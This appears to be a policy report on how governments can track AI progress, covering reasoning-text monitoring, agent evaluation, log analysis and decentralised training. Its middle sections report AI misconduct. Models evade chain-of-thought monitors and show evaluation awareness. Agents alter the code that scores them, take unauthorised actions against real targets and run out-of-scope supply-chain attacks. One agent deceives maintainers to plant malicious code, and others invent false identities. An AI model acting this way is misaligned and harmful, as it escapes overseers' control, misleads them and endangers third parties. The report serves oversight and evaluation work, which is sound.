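A task that costs $50,000 today would be affordable for an attacker with $500 after two years if prices fall tenfold a year, or after just under three if they fall fivefold. These estimates assume that price trends on benchmarks also hold for real work. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle, and that models below a certain size may be unable to act as capable agents at all. Compute shortages could also interrupt the fall in prices, at least for the best models. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch expects that shortages would raise the price of frontier access while everyday users moved to cheaper,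 smaller models.

### What evaluators can learn from the reasoning text

Reasoning text can help testers tell whether a model with a low score is sandbagging. It can also give them reason to doubt a good result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when Apollo Research tested Astra at a high effort setting, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, the figure for Astra was 50.6 per cent. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Apollo couldn't compare Astra with the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol in this way because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

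This source of evidence is weakening. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. The system card attributes most of the decline to shorter and sometimes empty reasoning text. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote more, but in some tests it still gave reasons that concealed what had influenced its answer.

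One explanation is that Astra needs to write less. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more than earlier models without reasoning text, and cited UK AISI's suggestion that the time horizon for such work may have grown about tenfold. *Think Fast* (2026), which tested 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, had found that this horizon doubled about every 373 days and had reached just over three minutes. At that rate, a tenfold increase would have taken more than three years. The size of the jump is uncertain, but a separate experiment, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, also found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at questions that require several linked steps.

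Astra also has more control over its reasoning text. OpenAI gave models instructions about this text, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. A model with this ability could make its reasoning look innocent, and Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI told it to.

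OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning in unrelated text, and judged it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Monitors also caught far more sabotage when they saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning. But actions alone don't show whether a model failed a test on purpose, so the loss of readable reasoning matters particularly to evaluators.

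The cause of the increase in control is disputed. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were alarmed by reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. They worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the increase.

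Google DeepMind has reported similar difficulties, describing Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remained readable (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Davies and Bearman propose that companies give qualified outsiders the raw reasoning text and details of the architecture, and report four measurements: how readable the text is, whether it reflects the model's real reasoning, how much harmful behaviour monitors miss, and how much the text helps monitors.

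Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports the full set, but each item has been reported by at least one of them. The companies use different tests, so their figures are hard to compare. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with deeper access, for example through embedded evaluators. A government testing body could ask for the raw text as a condition of its testing agreements and run the same tests on every company's models.

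### Indicators to add

A government that already tracks benchmark scores, time horizons and training compute would need several more measurements to keep up with reasoning models. Testers can take some of these using public access, but others depend on the developer.

| Indicator | What a change would tell officials | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score at several budgets, with the same scaffold | Whether a larger budget would reveal more ability | Public access; a version without safeguards for dangerous tasks |
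| Cost per successful task, at fixed difficulty | How soon more people will be able to afford the ability | Public access and prices |
| Best score among models that run on a personal computer | How quickly frontier abilities spread | Open weights |
| Training compute, divided into pre-training, reinforcement learning and generated data | Whether a flat total hides a change of method | Developer's records |
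| Time horizon without reasoning text | How much a model can do without leaving a readable record | Ideally, a setting that turns reasoning off |
| Readability and faithfulness of the reasoning, and the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss | How far evaluators can rely on the text | Raw reasoning text |

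## What do AI agents change?

An AI agent is a model placed in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again towards a goal. A reasoning model asked how to fix a program writes an answer, whereas an agent opens the program's files, changes the code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Officials who test an agent are therefore testing the tools and the loop as well as the model, and the agent can do real damage during the test.

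### The loop and the system around it

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026), a paper by a team from Princeton University, UK AISI and elsewhere, divides an agent's run into inputs, execution and outputs. The agent starts with a task, a set of tools and standing instructions, which the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's developer may each supply. At each step the model writes text, often including reasoning, and usually requests a tool, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The scaffold runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, along with any error message.

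The loop may run a few times or thousands. It ends when the model signals that it has finished, or when it reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A program or another model then grades the agent's submission.

The resulting score measures the whole system, including the model, scaffold, tools, permissions and budget. Tools limit what an agent can reach. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a tool for it or gives a browser or code tool the right credentials. Permissions determine what the agent can do without asking, and some coding agents have a setting that skips all approval requests.

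After an official test, a customer can change which tools and accounts an agent can use without changing the model. A government that tested a model with a code editor in March knows little about what the same model could do in June with a browser and a bank account.

### One model, two scores on the same day

In September 2026 ARC Prize published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day: 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. Both came from ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. The main difference was the scaffold, though the two scores also came from different reasoning settings. Comparing the scaffolds at the same setting gives a cleaner picture:

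| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard scaffold keeps only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter scaffold also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories.

OpenAI had complained about the standard approach in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI found that the scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.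 OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

As with compute budgets, officials need a fixed scaffold for comparing models and the best available one for warning about misuse. Comparing scores from different scaffolds is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. On that scaffold Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

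ARC Prize can see the notes a model writes in the standard set-up, but it can't see the reasoning that the better scaffold, the Provider Adapter, preserves. In another set-up, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote small software libraries for individual games. An agent that does this is extending its own scaffold during the test, so even a careful description of the starting conditions won't cover everything it uses.

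### Why long tasks are hard

Suppose a task has n steps, every step must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. Then:

P(success) = p^n

An agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). An agent that is 99.9 per cent reliable succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two, although the second agent is far more useful.

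The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of roughly 0.69 ÷ (1 − p) steps, which is 69 steps for the first agent and 693 for the second. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. This is one way time horizons can grow quickly while scores on short tasks barely change.

The simple model assumes that one mistake is fatal, but a real agent can often notice an error and fix it. If it repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes:

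P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

With p at 99 per cent and r at 90 per cent, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good. The agent's chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent, even though it makes as many mistakes as before. (The formula leaves out the extra steps that repairs take.)

GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest practice network, suggest that the ability to recover from mistakes matters a great deal. Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and Engadget reports that the median run took about 15 hours. If each run had 1,000 steps, an agent that had a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each step right but could not recover from mistakes would complete a run 37 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing 12 in a row would be about one in 160,000. It is more plausible that Astra recovered from many mistakes than that it made almost none.

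Whether an agent can recover from a mistake depends on the task as well as the agent. A programmer's agent can run the code, see that it fails and restore yesterday's version, but an agent can't unsend an email and may be unable to reverse a cryptocurrency payment. An agent can also misunderstand the task at the beginning and then carry out every later step competently, with no error message to alert it. Testers could measure recovery by introducing a fault partway through a run and recording whether the agent notices. They should also report which mistakes it could not have undone.

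### Reading the whole record

Most agent benchmarks record only whether the agent passed. Kirgis and colleagues argue that testers also need to examine the log of the agent's instructions, reasoning, tool use and results. The log can help testers tell whether an agent that fixed a software bug understood the problem or found the answer in the project's history, and whether an agent that failed lacked the ability or just the right tool.

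Their examples show that tests can both overstate and understate what agents can do. Some agents cheated, for example by altering the code that scored them. But a scoring bug in one set of tasks led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 per cent, and in some evaluations tool-use errors accounted for at least half of the failures.

Kirgis and colleagues tried their approach on a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded on all five attempts. (If the attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would pass about a third of tasks.) In the logs, they found that mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to understate performance on this measure by nearly 50 per cent. They also found failures that would probably be catastrophic in real use, which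 an official relying on the score would have missed.

Pass-or-fail scoring also doesn't distinguish minor failures from serious ones. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes a whole branch of a project. In customer service tests, some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

Logs help testers check their own work too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found a major bug in a scaffold only after evaluating agents with it, and had to drop the results. On two other benchmarks, agents broke an instruction in their final answer in over 60 per cent of failed tasks.

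The main difficulty is the volume of the logs, since a single run can contain millions of tokens. Testers use AI models to search them, and people check what the models flag. In October UK AISI released Transect, a free tool that helps testers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the original transcript.

After its own models went beyond the permitted limits in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic ran an automated scan for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. The search was thorough, but Anthropic was using its own model to look for misconduct by its own models. At this scale, even a reviewer that wrongly flagged only one transcript in a thousand would leave staff with about 9,200 to read.

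How well such searches work is still uncertain. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) says that much of the field's knowledge comes from informal experiments, and it lists how best to detect evaluation awareness as an open question. A search that finds no problems may therefore have missed them.

### Testing on the live internet and in simulation

A human attacker can search the web and download tools, so a realistic hacking test should let an agent do the same. UK AISI allowed this in a July 2026 evaluation, which its *Incident Report* says used seven models to compare two practice networks. Agents took unauthorised action against real targets in 10 of the 122 runs.

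It counted 19 unauthorised actions. Mythos 5, a later model in Anthropic's Mythos series, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of Sol's 35. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. The usual confidence intervals therefore don't apply, and 9 in 43 is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's normal rate.

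In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people in the attempt, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

The institute accepts that its own set-up contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. OpenAI notes that the prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how agents could use the internet. The behaviour also appeared in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain it. The institute could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real.

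The incident also exposed a weakness in how the institute supervised its tests. The behaviour began on 25 July, but staff did not discover it until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. They stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute has since decided to monitor evaluations as they run, require a reason for any internet access and check that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

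For its next study of this behaviour, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI replaced the real targets with an environment simulated entirely by language models, so that an agent could believe it was attacking a real project without reaching anything outside. As in July, the institute turned off the developer's cyber filters. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks when the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope.

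Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have refused, so the 29.2 per cent figure partly reflects how the testers handled these requests. An agent in a company with attentive supervisors might do better.

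The institute thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation. It is difficult to convince an agent that a simulation is real. In an experiment published in April, UK AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and pieced together a timeline of some of its research.

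In OpenAI's own test, the two models ranked in the opposite order. The test drew on an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and it measured whether models would exceed their authority when a task was difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Both results may be accurate, since the scenarios differed. But an official who had only OpenAI's result would conclude that Astra had solved the problem, so governments have good reason to design their own tests. A test based on a known incident also can't show how a model will behave in a situation nobody has thought of, and UK AISI calls finding failures in such situations an urgent open question.

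### How far agents can go

Agents have made the most convincing progress on long tasks where they can see and correct their mistakes, such as hacking and programming. On Zero Energy, the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in tokens. Governments preparing for AI-assisted hacking shouldn't assume that the cost of running an agent will deter attackers.

An agent that succeeds on a benchmark may still be unable to do a whole job. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a software benchmark, because working code may still be hard to read or maintain. Pop-ups and CAPTCHAs can hold back a web agent that is improving in other ways. ARC Prize warns that its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which has fixed rules and definite goals, doesn't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Research often lacks such rules and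 goals, which may help explain why models did poorly when METR asked them to design evaluations.

Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62 per cent of the new agent-tool packages published in February 2026, up from 6 per cent in January 2025. Developers have adopted coding agents quickly, but these figures don't measure how much time the agents saved or whether anyone needed the extra software. The independent evidence on productivity is mixed, with METR's examination of Anthropic and Naam's analysis of OpenAI's data supporting different conclusions.

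A government could get firmer evidence by randomly assigning similar tasks to staff with and without agents, then measuring how much finished work a reviewer accepts and how long the rest takes to correct. UK AISI and the government's Future of Work Unit have already run a pilot study of productivity on common workplace tasks.

### Tracking agents in use

Tests before release can't cover every tool and permission that customers will give an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only when Anthropic monitored the model in internal use, after a 24-hour review. The paper argues that oversight should rely more on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

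Governments can already learn something from the tools that agents use. Stein's study, part of a collaboration between UK AISI and the Bank of England, examined 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. All used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Stein collected the tools from public software sites and automatically sorted them by whether they read information, analyse it or change something. He also matched them to occupations to estimate how serious the consequences of their use might be.

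Tools that take action rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use over the 16 months. Software and other IT work accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of downloads. Finance was a smaller but more worrying area. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, reports that the number of MCP packages able to make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later, many of which handle cryptocurrency.

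This kind of monitoring is cheap and can give early notice. An unofficial tool for connecting agents to Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added its own and eight months before OpenAI did. But the study measured use by downloads, and Stein had no record of whether agents then called the tools. The download data covered only 42,498 tools, about a quarter of the total. The finding that half of use was in the United States probably understates activity elsewhere, because the data comes from a software site with mostly Western users.

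A government could set up a registry of agents in sensitive fields such as banking and power supply. Each entry would list the operator, the model, the tools and the actions the agent can take without approval. Stein notes that some regulators already monitor how far critical organisations depend on a few language models, and proposes also monitoring the tools these organisations' agents use. Starting with companies that already have a regulator would avoid registering every small business that uses an automated assistant.

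Agents could also carry identifiers, so a bank or website would know it was dealing with an agent and who was responsible for it. Identifiers would need to be hard to forge, since the agent in UK AISI's July test invented several false identities. Even then, they would mainly help with agents whose operators want to follow the rules.

Developers could give officials regular figures on how many agents they host, what tasks the agents perform and how often people step in. Incident reports would also cover failures and, preferably, near misses. Both developers and the organisations that agents target should file these reports, because a target may notice an incident first, as Hugging Face did.

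Privacy is a serious objection to collecting more than this. An agent's log may contain someone's emails, medical details or company secrets, and a government that routinely collected such logs would have a powerful means of surveillance. Totals and averages reveal much less, but they don't help investigators find out why a particular agent went wrong. As a reasonable compromise, operators could keep full logs for a limited period and hand over the relevant ones after a serious incident. Storing and searching the logs would still cost money, which would burden small operators most.

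These measures would reveal little about an agent that someone runs privately, using an open-weight model and home-made tools. Such agents may not be far behind the best. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Criminals have good reason to run agents this way and avoid registering them, so to track criminal use a government would have to rely on tests of open-weight models and reports from victims.

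## What does decentralised training change?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together, usually in one place. Large data centres are hard to hide and few companies can afford them, which helps a government work out who could build the next powerful system. Decentralised training could make that harder, because it trains one model on computers at separate sites joined by slow links. One company may do this across its own data centres, or many independent contributors may pool their machines over the internet.

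### Why developers normally train at one site

Chips usually share the work of training by dividing up the data. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes its part of a batch and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups must then combine these changes, called gradients, and update every copy before they start the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips exchange updates several times a second.

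The time for one exchange is roughly:

seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ link speed in bits per second

For a model with 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, the gradients take up 20 GB, or 160 gigabits.

| Link | One exchange | Average per step, exchanging every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s (data centre) | 0.4 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 160 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
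| 60 Mbit/s (typical home upload) | 44 minutes | 5 seconds |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that INTELLECT-1, a model of this size that the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet, took about 38 minutes to compute 100 steps, or 23 seconds a step. With a 1 Gbit/s link and an exchange after every step, waiting for the exchanges would have left the chips idle almost 90 per cent of the time. Exchanging every 500 steps would have cut this to just over 1 per cent.

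The example leaves out several things. The combined result has to travel back to each site, which roughly doubles the traffic, and some systems use 4 bytes per parameter. Slow or broken machines can hold up the others. The average also doesn't show that the chips still wait 160 seconds after every 500 steps unless the transfer happens in the background. Every site needs enough memory for the whole model. Most importantly, copies that train separately for 500 steps drift apart, so the finished model may be worse.

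### Training separately, then merging

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, limits the damage from this drift. As Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe it, each round works as follows:

1. All M sites start with the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps on its own data, without contacting the others.
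3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved: Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m.
4. The sites average these differences: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. An "outer" update applies the average to the old parameters. In its simplest form, θ_new = θ_old − α × Δ, where α sets the size of the change.

Suppose a parameter starts at 5.0 and two sites move it to 4.6 and 4.8. The differences, 0.4 and 0.2, average 0.3. If α is 1, the new value is 4.7, the same as averaging the two copies. DiLoCo's outer update also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. Its developers found that this greatly improved the model.

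The original DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). But the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tested DiLoCo with close to that many sites.

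A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges a few of the parameters at a time while training continues, which removes most of the pause.

### Sending less data and dividing up the model

Developers can also compress each exchange by storing each number less precisely or sending only the largest changes. Lidin and colleagues did both when they trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send every value at 32 bits. Each participant kept a record of what it had left out and added it to the next round, so small changes in the same direction added up until they were sent. The machines computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds communicating.

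In both DiLoCo and Covenant-72B, each site has to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. The Australian company Pluralis instead gives each machine a few of the model's layers. Each machine runs the data through its layers and passes the result to a machine that holds the next ones. These results are large too, and Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that they compressed them about a hundredfold. Larger models suit this approach because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that machines pass on but quadruples the computation. Communication therefore takes up a smaller share of the time.

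Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training. Contributors can generate attempts at problems on their own machines and send back the text, while a smaller group of machines updates the model. Their copies of the model can be several updates out of date, so nobody has to wait. Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they couldn't tell whether decentralisation was the reason.

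### One company with several data centres

Large companies are interested in decentralised training mainly because they struggle to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would connect the sites. In about 100 days they could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the compute used for xAI's Grok 4, then the largest known training run.

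The sites would exchange gradients after every step, so this design doesn't need DiLoCo. Each step would take nearly five seconds and each exchange less than a quarter of a second. Even if the chips sat idle during exchanges, training would take at most 5 per cent longer. The fibre connections would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres. The computers inside them would cost another $150 billion.

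The main technical uncertainty is the size of each batch. Epoch assumes that developers could process 1.1 billion tokens between updates without wasting much compute, which is 17 times the largest batch used for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Smaller batches would mean more frequent exchanges and longer waits. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, estimated that limits on moving data would begin to constrain training at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, less than this design would use. It also suggested much larger batches as a possible way around the problem.

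Companies already split training between sites on a smaller scale. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, though neither company has said how far apart the sites were. Epoch expects companies to prefer a single campus while they can find enough power for it, because linking distant sites adds engineering problems and requires permits from several states. It thinks they will link sites for clusters above about 10 gigawatts.

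In April 2026 Google DeepMind announced Decoupled DiLoCo, a version of DiLoCo designed for unreliable hardware. Failures are frequent when training uses many chips, and Meta's largest Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, without waiting for the rest, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data.

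Douillard (2026) reports that Google used Decoupled DiLoCo, a decentralised training method, to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In benchmark comparisons, models trained with the method averaged 64.1 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for conventionally trained models.

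In simulations with 1.2 million chips that often failed, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88 per cent of the time on useful work. Google's announcement gives 27 per cent for the conventional method, but the technical paper also reports 58 per cent for a conventional system that could keep running with fewer chips after a failure. Google has published no results for a model of frontier size.

### Many contributors over the internet

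Several start-ups want to train models on other people's computers. Prime Intellect and Nous Research, both American, accepted only approved participants in their early runs. Covenant AI and Pluralis have since let anyone with suitable hardware join. The table gives the best-documented runs, with compute calculated from the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens).

| Model | Developer and date | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants |
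|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved clusters |
| Consilience | Nous Research, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI, March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 at a time, open to all |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, open to all |

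Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind. Epoch's range for the runs up to 2025 extends to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so Consilience may have used more compute than these token counts imply. The training figures come from the developers, but anyone can download Covenant-72B and test it.

"Open to all" meant something different in each case. Covenant AI paid participants through a blockchain and expected each to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. A program called a validator tested whether a sample of submissions improved the model. It also penalised participants whose submissions helped more on random data than on their assigned data, a sign that they might have copied someone else.

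Pluralis used mostly consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run still achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of a centralised system. In smaller experiments, the method worked even when some machines were ten times as fast as others. Training suffered when fewer than about 85 per cent of machines took part in the averaging.

The resulting models are far behind the frontier. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6 per cent. Covenant-72B used little more than half as much training text, which is an achievement for a model trained over ordinary internet connections. But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, more than two and a half years before Covenant-72B, and it wasn't the best model even then. Consilience scored 24.2 per cent on the same test, about the same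 as guessing.

### Can they catch up?

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. Compute for frontier models was growing about fivefold a year, and the frontier was about 1,000 times ahead. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

years to catch up = log(1,000) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5

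Epoch's own figure is five and a half years, which would be mid-2031. It concluded that training over the internet was unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

The forecast assumes that bandwidth won't be the limiting factor. Epoch reasoned that developers could train much larger models by combining known methods of reducing communication, but acknowledged that many of the methods hadn't been tested at scale or together. Covenant-72B has since provided some support for this view, because it combined local training steps with heavy compression and lost little time to communication.

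Epoch saw the supply of compute as a more serious limit, and used two earlier projects to judge how much volunteers and investors might provide. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their home computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Over 100 days, that would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch estimated that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), also thought the supply of compute was the problem.

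Both comparisons may be too generous. Protein simulation is easier to divide among home computers than AI training, and Bitcoin miners earn a currency they can sell immediately. By mid-2025 the best-known decentralised AI start-ups had raised about $145 million between them, less than half a per cent of the value of Bitcoin mining equipment.

The developers mostly argue that decentralised training is feasible. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is "no core technical blocker" and that research can solve the problem of slow connections. Epoch largely agrees, so this doesn't answer its doubts about the supply of compute. Pluralis's better answer is that if no participant holds the complete model, nobody can simply copy it, so the contributors could charge for its use and share the income. That might attract far more hardware than volunteering does, but Pluralis hasn't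 yet shown that people will pay for such a model. Prime Intellect, meanwhile, trained its next large model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

Growth since INTELLECT-1 has also been slower than Epoch's long-run rate. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute about 15 months later, a growth rate of roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, training over the internet would keep pace with the frontier but not gain on it. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, and one large project could change the estimate.

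The EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP is much closer than the frontier, at about 21 times Covenant-72B's training compute. A decentralised run could reach it in early 2027 if growth in compute returned to 20-fold a year, or in early 2028 at fivefold. Covenant-72B took about 80 days to train, judging by its published settings. At the same speed, Covenant AI's network would need more than four years to reach the threshold, so it would have to grow considerably first.

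### What happens to oversight based on compute

When one company links its own data centres, officials can still find the sites. Even the smallest site in Epoch's design would use 300 megawatts, as much electricity as about 240,000 households. But the size of any one site no longer limits the size of the model a company can train, so officials need to add up the capacity of each company's sites and find out which are connected. The company remains legally responsible for the model wherever the chips are, although sites in several countries could complicate an inspection.

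A network of many contributors is harder to detect physically, because a home computer or a rack of eight chips doesn't stand out. Decentralised training also weakens checks by cloud companies. Governments have considered requiring these companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a powerful model. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could divide a training run among several cloud providers, so that each sees only a modest job. The providers would have to share information to detect the full run, and less frequent communication between the sites leaves them with less evidence.

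Splitting a training run across sites doesn't change its legal status, because the thresholds in the EU and California apply to the total compute used for a model. But it makes that total harder to verify if the developer wants to hide it. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled this possibility and found that small sites could together exceed the legal thresholds at extra cost, though nobody has demonstrated this at that scale.

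Current decentralised training projects publicly announce their runs to attract contributors, and they publish the number of parameters and tokens. An official can use these figures to calculate the compute for Covenant-72B in a minute, which is impossible for most closed frontier models.

Decentralised training makes legal responsibility less clear. A law that places duties on a model's provider works well when one company trains the model, but in an open network one group may write the software, another may choose the data and hundreds of people may supply the chips. For now, governments usually have an obvious organisation to contact. Pluralis runs the service that admits machines to its network and the servers that save copies of the model's progress, and Covenant AI relies on a validator to decide whose work counts. Kryś and colleagues found that no training network was fully decentralised,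 but that some developers wanted full decentralisation. If they succeed, a government may have nobody to ask for information and nobody who could stop the run. Pluralis-8B kept training through hundreds of departures, so shutting down some of the machines would have achieved little.

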